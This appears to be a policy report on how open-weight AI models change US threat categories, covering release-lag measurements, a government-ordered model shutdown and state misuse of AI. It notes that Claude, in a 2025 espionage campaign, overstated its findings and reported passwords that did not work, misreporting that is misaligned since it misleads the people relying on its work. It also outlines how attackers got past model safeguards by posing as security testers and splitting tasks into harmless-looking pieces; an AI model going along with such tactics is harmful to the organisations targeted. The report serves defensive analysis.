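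An open-weight model removes part of this constraint, because bombing a server doesn't destroy the other copies. But it does not give a group safe territory, trained people or a patron. Judging from these cases, a private group that gains only a powerful tool is more likely to carry out one serious attack than a campaign. The five cases were chosen because they are well known, so they cannot show how often groups tried and failed unnoticed.

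American planners did not move an adversary to a different category in any of the five cases. They changed budgets, defences and legal lists instead. This worked reasonably well against drones and software flaws, where the remedy hardly depended on who the attacker was. It worked worst against the Houthis, because planners still expected a minor demand on the force when they had to keep up the defence for years against a group that could fight like a state.

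| Case | What spread, and to whom | What they did with it | One effect or a campaign | Best explanation | What planners changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Bombs, to nine states at most at one time and no armed group | Deterred enemies; no use in war since 1945 | Permanent threat | Cost, organisation and political will | Missile defences and diplomacy; "rogue" label unchanged |
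| Aum Shinrikyo, 1994–95 | Published science, to a rich sect | Two main attacks, 22 deaths | Isolated attacks, then collapse | Poor leadership and inexperienced staff | Emergency training; terrorist listing until 2022 |
| Islamic State drones, 2016–17 | $2,000 commercial drones, to a group holding cities | Up to 100 or more bombings a month | Campaign of under a year | Open technology, then territory and bureaucracy | $700 million for defences; still a terrorist group |
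| Houthi missiles and drones, from 2023 | Iranian parts and expertise, to a movement governing northern Yemen | More than 100 ships attacked by January 2025 | Campaign lasting years | State sponsorship and strong local institutions | Naval deployments and four changes of legal label; still non-state |
| Leaked NSA exploit, 2017 | Free code, to states and criminals alike | More than 200,000 computers infected by WannaCry | One large effect for each attack | Free copying; state hackers caused most damage | Sanctions and criminal charges; North Korea still "rogue" |

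## How long frontier AI capability takes to reach open-weight models

The NSA's Windows exploit became available to everyone on the day it leaked, but open-weight models take some months to match a new ability of closed models. This delay, called the release lag, is the time planners have before every type of adversary can download the same ability. Several groups measured it in 2026, mostly for hacking, where a test can clearly show whether an attack worked.

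### Britain's measurement of July 2026

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones at hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used two kinds of test.

The first was a set of 70 short tasks, which AISI graded by the experience a person would need to solve them. Eighteen needed only a technical background, and eight needed ten years or more in cybersecurity. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, a model five months older.

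For the second test, AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the best at hacking. The 4 to 7 month range therefore describes the best open-weight model, and others can be further behind.

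AISI treated the network results as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than short tasks. It also could not tell whether a model that stalled lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had failed to sustain a long plan. This matters for judging adversaries because an experienced operator could make up for a model's poor planning, but a beginner could not.

The models were cheap to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28 on short tasks that both always solved.

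The simulated networks were easier to attack than well-defended real ones because they had no active defenders or security software, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI tested only hacking and warned against applying the result to other abilities, so a planner cannot use it to judge how far open-weight models trail in, say, weapons design. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen, and it did not know whether open-weight models would follow them as quickly.

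### Kimi K3 and the tests that followed

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model between those dates. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put K3 well behind the leading US models and ahead of GLM-5.2. On The Last Ones, a 32-step attack test, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven.

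The institutes also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The leading US models took full control of the target in an average of 20 cases, while K3 did so in none.

The gap would have been narrower for an adversary than these scores suggest. The institutes tested the US models with their developers' outer safeguards switched off, to measure the most the models could do, but the public versions have those safeguards on. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

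One possible reason for K3's weakness at hacking is distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* pointed out that Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would learn plenty of programming but little advanced hacking. This explanation fits the scores, but the tests cannot confirm it.

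The weakness did not last long among open-weight models as a group. Z.ai released GLM 5.3 in August, four months after Mythos Preview became available to selected partners. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI and software flaws by researchers at the US standards agency NIST and two universities, cites Anthropic's own comparison of the two models on flaws in browser software. GLM 5.3 produced complete attacks in 12 per cent of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 14 per cent.

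In December, AISI compared Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, with Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June (AISI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The two performed about equally on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the earlier one, although neither completed the hardest. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held while the level of ability that anyone could download had risen. A successful run cost about $42, according to Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026). Moonshot had said that it cut hacking data before releasing the weights, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). If so, the cut did not stop the model that AISI tested from matching Mythos 5.

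By then, closed models had improved again. On 1 December, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). That network has stronger security controls, and AISI had not planted a route through it. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

### Why the estimates differ

Published estimates of the lag run from three months to more than a year, partly because researchers compare different abilities. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model about six months behind in general ability but only four months behind in hacking. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, compared general scores in December and put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

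Researchers also measure the lag between different events. AISI compared release dates. Lbath and colleagues used a similar method with twelve security tests and found a lag of about eight months. They also measured the time from the first documented case of any system finding and confirming flaws in real software without human help to the first published case of an open-weight model doing so, which gave a lag of 10 to 14 months. They called these figures upper bounds because the first case could involve a system that only a company's own staff could use, while an open-weight model's success counted only once somebody had published it.

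| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (2024), in Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), *Beyond the Binary* | Various tasks | 5–22 months |
| AISI, for most of 2025 | Hacking tests | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking tests, GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026 | Hacking tests, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
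| Lbath and colleagues, November 2026 | Twelve security tests | About 8 months |
| Lbath and colleagues, November 2026 | First documented use on real software | 10–14 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General scores, Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months |

The lag has clearly shrunk since 2024, when it reached 22 months for some tasks. It is less clear whether it shrank during 2026, because estimates for that year vary more by method than by date. For hacking tests, most of the 2026 estimates are close to half a year.

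### What a constant lag means

Suppose that the ability of the best closed models doubles every D months, and that open-weight models reach each level L months after closed ones. If a closed model's ability is C today, after t months the best closed model will have ability C × 2^(t ÷ D). The best open-weight model will then have the ability that closed models had L months earlier, which is C × 2^((t − L) ÷ D). When we divide the first expression by the second, C and t cancel out:

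closed ability ÷ open ability = 2^(L ÷ D)

The closed models' lead is therefore a fixed multiple that does not shrink with time, as long as L and D stay the same.

A 2026 study by Lyptus Research measured models' hacking ability by time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, counted in the time the task takes a human. According to the news site The Decoder, the study used 291 tasks and found that the horizon had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, reaching roughly three hours with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex in early 2026. Open-weight models were also about 5.7 months behind, so closed models stay one doubling ahead, with a time horizon about twice as long.

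If both trends continued from a closed model with a three-hour horizon, the figures would be:

| Months from the start | Best closed model | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 5.7 | 6 hours | 3 hours |
| 11.4 | 12 hours | 6 hours |
| 17.1 | 24 hours | 12 hours |

In every row, the closed model is twice as capable as the open-weight model, but the open-weight model reaches any given level 5.7 months after the closed one. For example, a port's computers might withstand every model with a horizon below twelve hours. Closed models reach twelve hours after 11.4 months, and anyone who can run a downloaded model has that capability after 17.1 months. Closed models have reached 24 hours by then, but this helps the port's owner only if the owner is using one to find and repair the port's weaknesses.

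Relative advantages in AI persist even as any given level of capability becomes easier to obtain. Relative advantage matters most when two sides use AI against each other, as when one country's analysts search for intrusions that another country's hackers try to hide. The United States could keep such a lead over a near-peer for years. The absolute level of capability matters most when the target does not adapt. Against an unpatched hospital network, for example, a criminal gang with an older model may be as dangerous as a state. Adversary categories that rank opponents by relative strength can therefore remain accurate for a war between states but become misleading about who can attack a hospital.

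The factor of two is sensitive to both the lag and the doubling time. AISI's estimate of the doubling time before Mythos Preview stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out any single model. Combined with a lag of 4 to 7 months, that gives a lead of 1.7 to 3.3 times. Faster progress increases the lead for a given lag. With a lag of 5.7 months and a doubling time of 4.1 months, the lead rises from 2 to about 2.6 times. The formula assumes smooth growth, but the models of April 2026 made a sudden jump. A doubled time horizon also does not mean an attacker does twice the damage.

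Spending more to run a model can outweigh the lag in open-weight capability. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus let it process ten million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) instead of two million. That gain of about 3.4 times is equivalent to about ten months of progress at the study's rate. If extra spending helps open-weight models in the same way, a user with a larger budget could get more from a downloaded model than a poorer user gets from the best closed one.

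### Why large investors stay ahead

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explained why the spread of AI need not remove the leaders' advantage. The cost of training a model to a given level falls each year because chips become cheaper and training methods use them better. More organisations can then afford to reach that level (the "access effect"), but every organisation, including the leaders, can also train a better model for the same money (the "performance effect").

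Suppose a dollar buys twice as much effective training each year. Next year, a laboratory with $10 million can train a model that would cost $20 million today, but others have already trained models that good. A company with $1 billion can train one that would cost $2 billion today, which may be better than any existing model. Pilz, Heim and Brown therefore expected large investors to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and wanted governments to use the time before others caught up to prepare.

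Large investors can also get more from the same capability. They own more chips, so they can run more copies of a model and let each one work for longer, and the Lyptus result shows how much capability extra running time can add. A state that can run ten thousand copies against an enemy's networks has a greater capability than a gang that can run ten, even if both downloaded the same model.

Open-weight releases speed up the access effect because a small group can use a model that Z.ai or Moonshot has already paid to train. Distillation may speed it up too, by letting a smaller company learn from a leader's expensive model. The largest investors still reach new capabilities first, but open-weight releases and distillation shorten the time before others have them. The argument applies to investors rather than countries, so a wealthy state with few chips or little interest in AI would not get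 these benefits.

### What a download does not supply

A published model is a very large file that takes expensive hardware to run. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each takes up one byte, the weights fill 2,800 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100, a chip designed for AI, has 80 gigabytes of memory and costs roughly $40,000, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Holding the weights alone would then take 35 chips, which cost about $1.4 million. Compressing each parameter to half a byte would reduce that to 18 chips and about $720,000, possibly with some loss of quality. The owner would also need servers, electricity and extra memory to run the model.

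The cost of buying the hardware rules out most individuals but not a ministry or a rich criminal group. Renting is far cheaper. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights and running them on rented cloud chips, and AISI's run on a simulated network cost $46 at advertised prices. Renters give up some secrecy, because the company that owns the chips keeps an account for each customer, and it can close that account.

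Skilled operators are harder to obtain. They must choose a target, judge whether a result is real, and decide what to do when the model gets stuck, as GLM-5.2 typically did about a third of the way through the simulated attack. Better models reduce this need. Lbath and colleagues found that by November 2026 open-weight systems could find and confirm flaws in real software without human help, and people not credited in any earlier record received 70 per cent of the credits for flaws disclosed that year. Some of them were probably using AI, although most records do not name the tool. Finding a flaw is only one part of an operation, as Russia's NotPetya attack showed.

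An attacker also needs access to the target. In The Last Ones, AISI placed the model inside the network at the start, but a real attacker has to get in first, and some of the most valuable military networks have no connection to the internet. Published fixes can help an attacker exploit ordinary software. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM 5.3 produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each. But a browser attack works only if the victim is running a vulnerable version and opens the attacker's page.

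Public records are consistent with the idea that these other requirements slow attackers down. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 new software flaws in the first ten months of 2026, more than twice as many as a year earlier. Yet for flaws that attackers used within three months of publication, the median delay before the US government listed them as exploited was still between two and five days, as it had been every year since 2022. The researchers suggested that defenders may have kept pace, or that attackers may not yet use AI widely or in ways that the records detect. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and the list includes only attacks that somebody noticed.

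The release lag differs from the time a particular adversary needs to put a model to effective use. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) separates the two by adding a delay for each actor between the publication of the weights and effective use. If the release lag is five months, a state intelligence service with its own chips and staff might need another two weeks, while a small gang might need another year or never manage it. A defender can measure the release lag fairly well but has to estimate the additional delay for each adversary.

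### What governments can switch off

The US government can restrict a closed model within hours, as it did on 12 June 2026. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company could comply only by disabling both models for all its customers, and it did so that day. Its other models stayed available. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

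The government had not disclosed the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) appeared, and the public knows its reasons only at second hand. Anthropic said that the letter cited national security without giving details, and that it understood officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration in which the technique revealed a few minor, known flaws, and it said that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but it also admitted that perfect protection against such techniques was probably impossible for any company.

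Both models were offline for 18 days, according to *Model Panic*, a commentary from the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 four days after the order. The Commerce Department had no comparable way to withdraw that model, because the developer was in Beijing and users could keep their own copies.

Before an open-weight model is released, a government can press a company in its territory to publish it or forbid the company from doing so. After release, the government can act against people who misuse the model or firms that rent out computing power, but not against the model itself. Licence terms are a weak substitute. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Özcan and colleagues noted allegations that the Chinese military had used them.

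Clark observed in *Import AI 465* that most AI policy assumes a small number of companies whose services a government can regulate, and that powerful open-weight models undo this assumption. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with the developers of such models, but the events of June support him. R Street drew the opposite policy conclusion from the same facts. It argued that restricting one model controls only who can use it easily, while the capability spreads by other routes, and that shutdowns push customers towards Chinese alternatives. It cited two security firms that had achieved results comparable to Mythos's on the same software with older open-weight models. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because searching where someone has already found flaws is easier than deciding where to look.

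Commey's model helps show what a restriction can achieve by accounting for who has another route to the same ability. A state might steal the weights, distil the model or buy access through intermediaries. Small criminal groups and small hospitals trying to defend themselves usually cannot. If an actor needs T years on average to find a substitute, and is equally likely to succeed at any moment, its chance of having one after t years is 1 − e^(−t ÷ T). For illustration, Commey set T at about 1.05 years for sophisticated adversaries and 1.43 years for ordinary defenders.

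After one year of restriction, the sophisticated adversary would have a 61 per cent chance of having found a substitute and the defender a 50 per cent chance. Publishing the weights at the start would have raised both to 100 per cent, a gain of 39 points for the adversary and 50 for the defender. A petty criminal with no other route would have gained nearly 100 points. The rates are assumed, and Commey did not conclude that publication is always better, since new criminals may do more harm than new defenders prevent. But the calculation suggests that withholding a model does more to preserve a state's advantage over a gang than to hold back the state.

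The June order also shortened the time that hospitals, software companies and allied governments had to use Mythos 5 for defense before anyone could download an equally capable model. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests after four or five months, and the shutdown took up 18 days, about an eighth of that period.

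## Whether weaker hostile states can catch up with major powers

Iran and North Korea can download an open-weight model on the day a company publishes it. Both governments employ trained hackers and engineers and can afford the hardware, so they can make better use of a model than most private groups. American planners have usually treated them as rogue states, weaker overall than a near-peer such as China. The more a state's strength comes from software, the more access to the same model could narrow that gap.

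### Software and factories

An AI model can take over part of the military work that depends mainly on skilled people at computers, such as breaking into networks, sorting intelligence, drafting plans and writing propaganda. It helps less with tasks that depend mainly on factories, chips, missiles and ships. A model can help an engineer design a rocket motor, but people still have to find the materials, build the motor and test it.

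| Task | What an open-weight model adds | What Iran or North Korea still needs | Gap with a major power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Finds flaws, writes attack code, explores networks | A way in, operators, computing power | Narrows most, above all against poorly defended targets |
| Intelligence analysis | Translates and sorts large amounts of data | Satellites, spies, intercepted messages | Narrows for public information, little for secrets |
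| Planning | Drafts and criticises plans, runs simulations | Forces able to carry the plan out | Narrows on paper |
| Propaganda | Writes in many languages at little cost | An audience | Narrows in volume, hardly in reach |
| Missiles and drones | Guidance software, help in finding faults | Motors, materials, test flights, production lines | Narrows for cheap drones, little for advanced missiles |
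| Ships, aircraft, air defence | Some help with design and maintenance | Shipyards, engines, radars, years of practice | Hardly changes |

A rocket test in Yemen illustrates the limits of AI's help to weaker forces. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group in the north of the country, which the Houthis govern, that used Claude in place of software engineers. The group had one copy of the model write code, another do research and a third check the code. It adapted free autopilot software to a flight computer of the kind found in a phone. The group then launched a guided rocket, which apparently failed, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. It was also working on a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometres. Anthropic had no evidence that the group had put a working weapon into service.

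The model could speed up the work between launches, but the Yemeni group still needed more rockets and launches. North Korea and Iran already have missile factories, test sites and engineers who have learned from many failures. They could probably get more from the same software than the group did, because fewer other requirements would hold them back.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-documented case of a state handing cyber work to a model involves China. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using its programming tool, Claude Code, for cyberattacks, and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored the hackers. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), they targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic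 confirmed that they broke into a handful.

The hackers built a program that divided each operation into small tasks and gave them to separate copies of Claude. They told Claude that they worked for security firms testing clients' defences, and each task looked harmless by itself. People chose the targets and decided when to move from surveying a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen passwords, and which data to take. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. At its busiest, the system made several requests a second, far faster than a person could type them.

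In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an attack and exploring the network behind it, while an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. At ten minutes for every four hours, one person could in principle supervise 24 attacks at once. The number was lower in practice because operators had to check Claude's results. It often overstated what it had found, reported passwords that did not work, and presented public information as important discoveries.

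A weaker state could copy much of this method. The hackers relied mostly on free security tools and wrote code mainly to connect them to the model. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen every kind of attacker it investigated work this way, and free software such as PentAGI, a hacking framework built around AI agents, reproduced much of the method. The Chinese hackers depended on a closed model, and Anthropic banned their accounts as it identified them. By mid-2026 they would have had an alternative, because GLM-5.2 had matched, in AISI's hacking tests, a Claude model released after the campaign.

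When a few people can supervise many attacks, a country with a small number of good hackers benefits more than one with thousands. However, each attack also uses computing power, so a state with more chips can run more of them. The campaign was therefore good evidence that states can save labour this way, but much weaker evidence that a poor state can match a rich one.

### Models in the Chinese armed forces

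Chinese military researchers have used American models alongside privately run ones. Anthropic banned a user it linked to Chinese research institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Sciences. The user had built software with about 16 modules for jamming radars and suppressing air defences. It estimated what an enemy's radars could detect, ranked targets, and assigned jamming aircraft to them over several days. Partway through the project, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker, major air bases and Patriot missile batteries.

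The same user ran another model, which Anthropic did not name, on an internal network and connected the finished software to it. Anthropic could block the user from Claude but not from the private model. A private model is also better suited to secret work because no foreign company sees the questions.

A second user, probably connected to the Chinese army, submitted surveillance records about one person to what appeared to be Moonshot's Kimi model and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. The records came from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. According to Anthropic, Moonshot was secretly forwarding some customers' requests to Claude, so the records reached an American company, perhaps without the user ever finding out. Anyone who uses a model over the internet runs a similar risk of exposing data, but a user who downloads the weights and runs them privately does not.

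### Iran and North Korea

Iranian users have used AI against both foreign targets and their own population. One used Claude to compile handbooks for targeting American naval forces. The material included names of US personnel taken from captions on military photographs, the identification codes that ships and aircraft broadcast, and programs for requesting commercial satellite images. The user also collected known flaws in the satellite terminals and control equipment that ships carry. Anthropic said the material came from public sources, so a team of analysts could have assembled it without AI. The model saved labour and may have made the handbooks easier to keep up to date, but Iran would still need a missile that could get past a warship's defences.

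Other Iranian users worked for state propaganda bodies. They wrote manuals, invented personas and produced material in six languages, with plans for 20. Anthropic rated the reach of these operations at three on a six-point scale, because the content had spread across several platforms but had not reached the mainstream media or a wide public. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also found that AI had not given propagandists from Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia a breakthrough. In Anthropic's cases, the operations with the widest real audiences were those that could use state broadcasters. AI makes propaganda easier to write, but a state with a small foreign audience gains little from producing more of it.

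The Iranian government may have gained most from AI at home. Two linked security units used Claude to build surveillance tools, including a browser extension that was disguised as a prayer-times program and collected the identities of social media users. One unit analysed 155,216 posts and picked out 39 opposition accounts. This work may help the regime survive, which planners usually assume is the aim of rogue states, but it adds nothing to Iran's strength against the United States.

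North Korea has used AI mainly for hacking and making money. Google Threat Intelligence Group observed APT45, a hacking group tied to North Korea, sending thousands of repetitive AI prompts to analyse known software flaws and check whether attack code worked. Google judged that the group could not practically have managed such a large collection of attacks without AI. Another North Korean group used Google's Gemini model to gather intelligence on its targets, according to Security Affairs' *Google*. In 2025 Anthropic found North Koreans using Claude to win and keep remote programming jobs at American companies under false identities.

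These reports cover only part of what the two governments do, because each company sees only its own customers. If North Korea runs a Chinese model on its own computers, neither Google nor Anthropic will know. Still, Iranian users relied on foreign phone numbers and disguised connections to reach Claude when they could have downloaded other models, perhaps because they found Claude better or more convenient, or lacked the hardware to run a large model. As open-weight models improve, they have less reason to do this. Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian malware developer, although it was less consistent when he split the work into innocent-looking pieces. A developer with his own copy of an open-weight model could train it not to refuse.

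### The pacing threat as supplier

Chinese companies publish the leading open-weight models, so China now supplies AI models to Iran, North Korea, and companies and governments allied with the United States. Calling China the pacing threat is more complicated when it is also a supplier.

In *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research centre, Remler (2026) counted seven leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. He distinguished two ways their models could harm the United States. The Chinese Communist Party can use the models directly, since a 2017 law requires companies to support intelligence work. The models can also spread abroad and create dependence, even if Beijing does nothing further.

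The Soviet Union supplied weaker states such as Iraq and North Korea with tanks and missiles. China has less control over who benefits from its companies' published AI models than the Soviet Union had over who benefited from its weapons. Moscow chose its customers, did not equip NATO and could withhold spare parts. A Chinese company that publishes a model makes it available to everyone, including Taiwan, and cannot take it back from a government that later falls out with Beijing.

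Remler thought Beijing would gain influence anyway, because foreign users would build their systems around Chinese models, take on the party's views and inherit the models' security flaws. The security argument is stronger. He reported that AI agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions, a risk for any allied ministry that lets such an agent read its email. The evidence on political influence is more mixed. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, the model agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic.

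China also depends on American models for part of what it supplies. Anthropic reported that seven Chinese laboratories had used networks of fraudulent accounts or purchased transcripts to train their models on Claude's answers. It counted more than 151 million exchanges from Alibaba between May and July 2026. Before releasing GLM 5.3, Z.ai collected answers to hacking challenges from another American company's best model, after Claude Fable's safeguards had frustrated its first attempts. Anthropic competes with these companies and has an interest in emphasising how much they rely on its models. But if its account is right, some of the hacking ability that Iran can download came from American models through Chinese ones, and American companies could slow the supply by guarding their models better.

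Governments have little time to examine a new Chinese model before everyone has it. Remler wanted the US Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each release. British and American testers came fairly close with Kimi K3 in July 2026, publishing their results a week after its launch and a few days before the planned release of the weights. Planners can learn from such a test what all their adversaries are about to acquire, whereas they learn only about China from an assessment of a new Chinese warship.

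### Producers and dependants

*Sovereign by necessity?* divides countries into producer states, in practice the United States and China, and dependent states, which are all the others, dependent to varying degrees. This division does not match the adversary categories. Russia counts as a near-peer under the US Army's definition, but this division groups it with Iran and North Korea, and also with Britain and Japan.

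Russian behaviour supports the grouping. Anthropic found Russian-speaking spies, whose work matched public reports on the hacking group Midnight Blizzard, using Claude to rebuild their malware whenever security products detected it. They targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole the development software for a drone's vision system. In another case, an operator handling data for an agency linked to Russia's defence ministry used DeepSeek, which passed the requests to Claude, exposing working passwords for a government database. Although Russia has nuclear weapons and a large army, some of its people were relying on two foreign AI suppliers at once.

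States can depend on others for AI to varying degrees. The most expensive form of independence is training leading models, and its cost has been growing by a factor of two to three and a half each year, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*. At that rate, training a leading model in three years would cost 8 to 43 times as much as it does today. Running somebody else's model is much cheaper, and it gives a government control over its data and some protection against being cut off.

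Mali is an example of how little a state may need to build a large surveillance system. A single consultant used Claude to build one for the country's intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards on all three mobile networks. Mali depended on foreign companies to build the system, but the finished version ran on local models, so Anthropic could not disable it by closing the consultant's account.

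The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models showed American allies that Washington could cut off their access without notice. Open-weight models are a hedge against that, but the best ones come from China, and *Sovereign by necessity?* warns that relying on them is politically risky. One member of an alliance could defend its ports with an American model while another uses a model from China, the pacing threat. A label such as "near-peer" helps little with this problem, which arises from the technology an adversary supplies rather than how it fights.

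### China's computing gap

China is closer to the United States in its models than in the computers that run them. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the country's largest AI data centres. Using satellite images and public documents, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that it has only about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and they expected Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) put the site's capacity at the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which implies well over a million for Colossus 2.

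Chip production figures also suggest a large gap between the two countries, which a comparison of two sites cannot establish by itself. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimated that Huawei would produce about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei's main obstacle at present is its supply of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI chip fast enough to keep it busy. Epoch AI expected that by 2028 Nvidia would have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, a combined lead of about 99 times. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it could make only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output. Chinese companies can also use foreign chips, so their total computing power is larger than Huawei's production suggests.

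Whether China is a peer in AI depends on the measure, much as Russia's status depends on whether planners count its economy or its army. China is months behind in models and much further behind in domestic chips, but it is far ahead of Iran and North Korea. If one copy of Kimi K3 fills 35 H100 chips, a site with Horinger's capacity could hold roughly 2,300 copies, while a country with a thousand smuggled H100s could hold 28. Each copy can handle many requests at once, so 28 would be plenty for a hacking campaign against selected targets, though far too few to read everything a large intelligence service collects.

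### The case that factories still decide

If every army can obtain the same software, their other differences, such as how many missiles they have, should matter more. Suppose a major power has 1,000 missiles, a weaker state has 100, and one missile in ten hits its target. The major power gets 100 hits and the weaker state gets 10. If an open-weight model doubles both sides' accuracy, the totals rise to 200 and 20. The major power still gets ten times as many hits because it has ten times as many missiles.

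The example assumes that both sides gain equally, which favors the weaker state. A major power has more computing power, more data from its own sensors and more engineers to fit the model into its weapons. It may also have better unpublished models. In Horowitz's terms, it has greater adoption capacity, and it can pay to rebuild its forces around the software. The gap between the two states may therefore widen even though the model is free.

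Iran's naval handbooks fit this view, since the user could list American ships but not add to Iran's missiles. The failed rocket in Yemen and the war in Ukraine fit it too. In Ukraine, neither side keeps an advantage in software or tactics for long, and both still need enormous supplies of shells, drones and soldiers. On this view, planners can keep treating China as a near-peer and Iran and North Korea as weaker states, because a war with China would still differ in size and duration from a war with either of the others.

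### The case that a weak state can do serious harm at home

The missile example also supports the opposite argument, because the weaker state's hits doubled. A ten-to-one ratio may decide a battle, but the damage a government suffers depends on the absolute number of hits. Remler made this argument about China, writing that a Chinese system able to run a cyber campaign by itself is a threat whether or not an American one is better. The argument applies at least as well to a government that downloads such a system instead of building it.

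The argument that weaker states can catch up is strongest for attacks on civilian networks, where the attacker does not have to defeat the other side's forces first. North Korea needed decades to build a missile that could reach the American mainland, but its hackers can already reach any American computer connected to the internet. The United States can have far better hackers than North Korea and still have thousands of hospitals, ports and water companies with poorly maintained networks. Russia's NotPetya attack combined a leaked exploit with skilled operators. An open-weight model could give a smaller state new exploits and some of that skill.

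The label "rogue state" does not predict this danger well, because planners who use it focus on weapons of mass destruction, missile defences and wars in the state's own region. A state could become as good as a major power at breaking into networks without changing any of the figures Aspin's planners used to judge such enemies.

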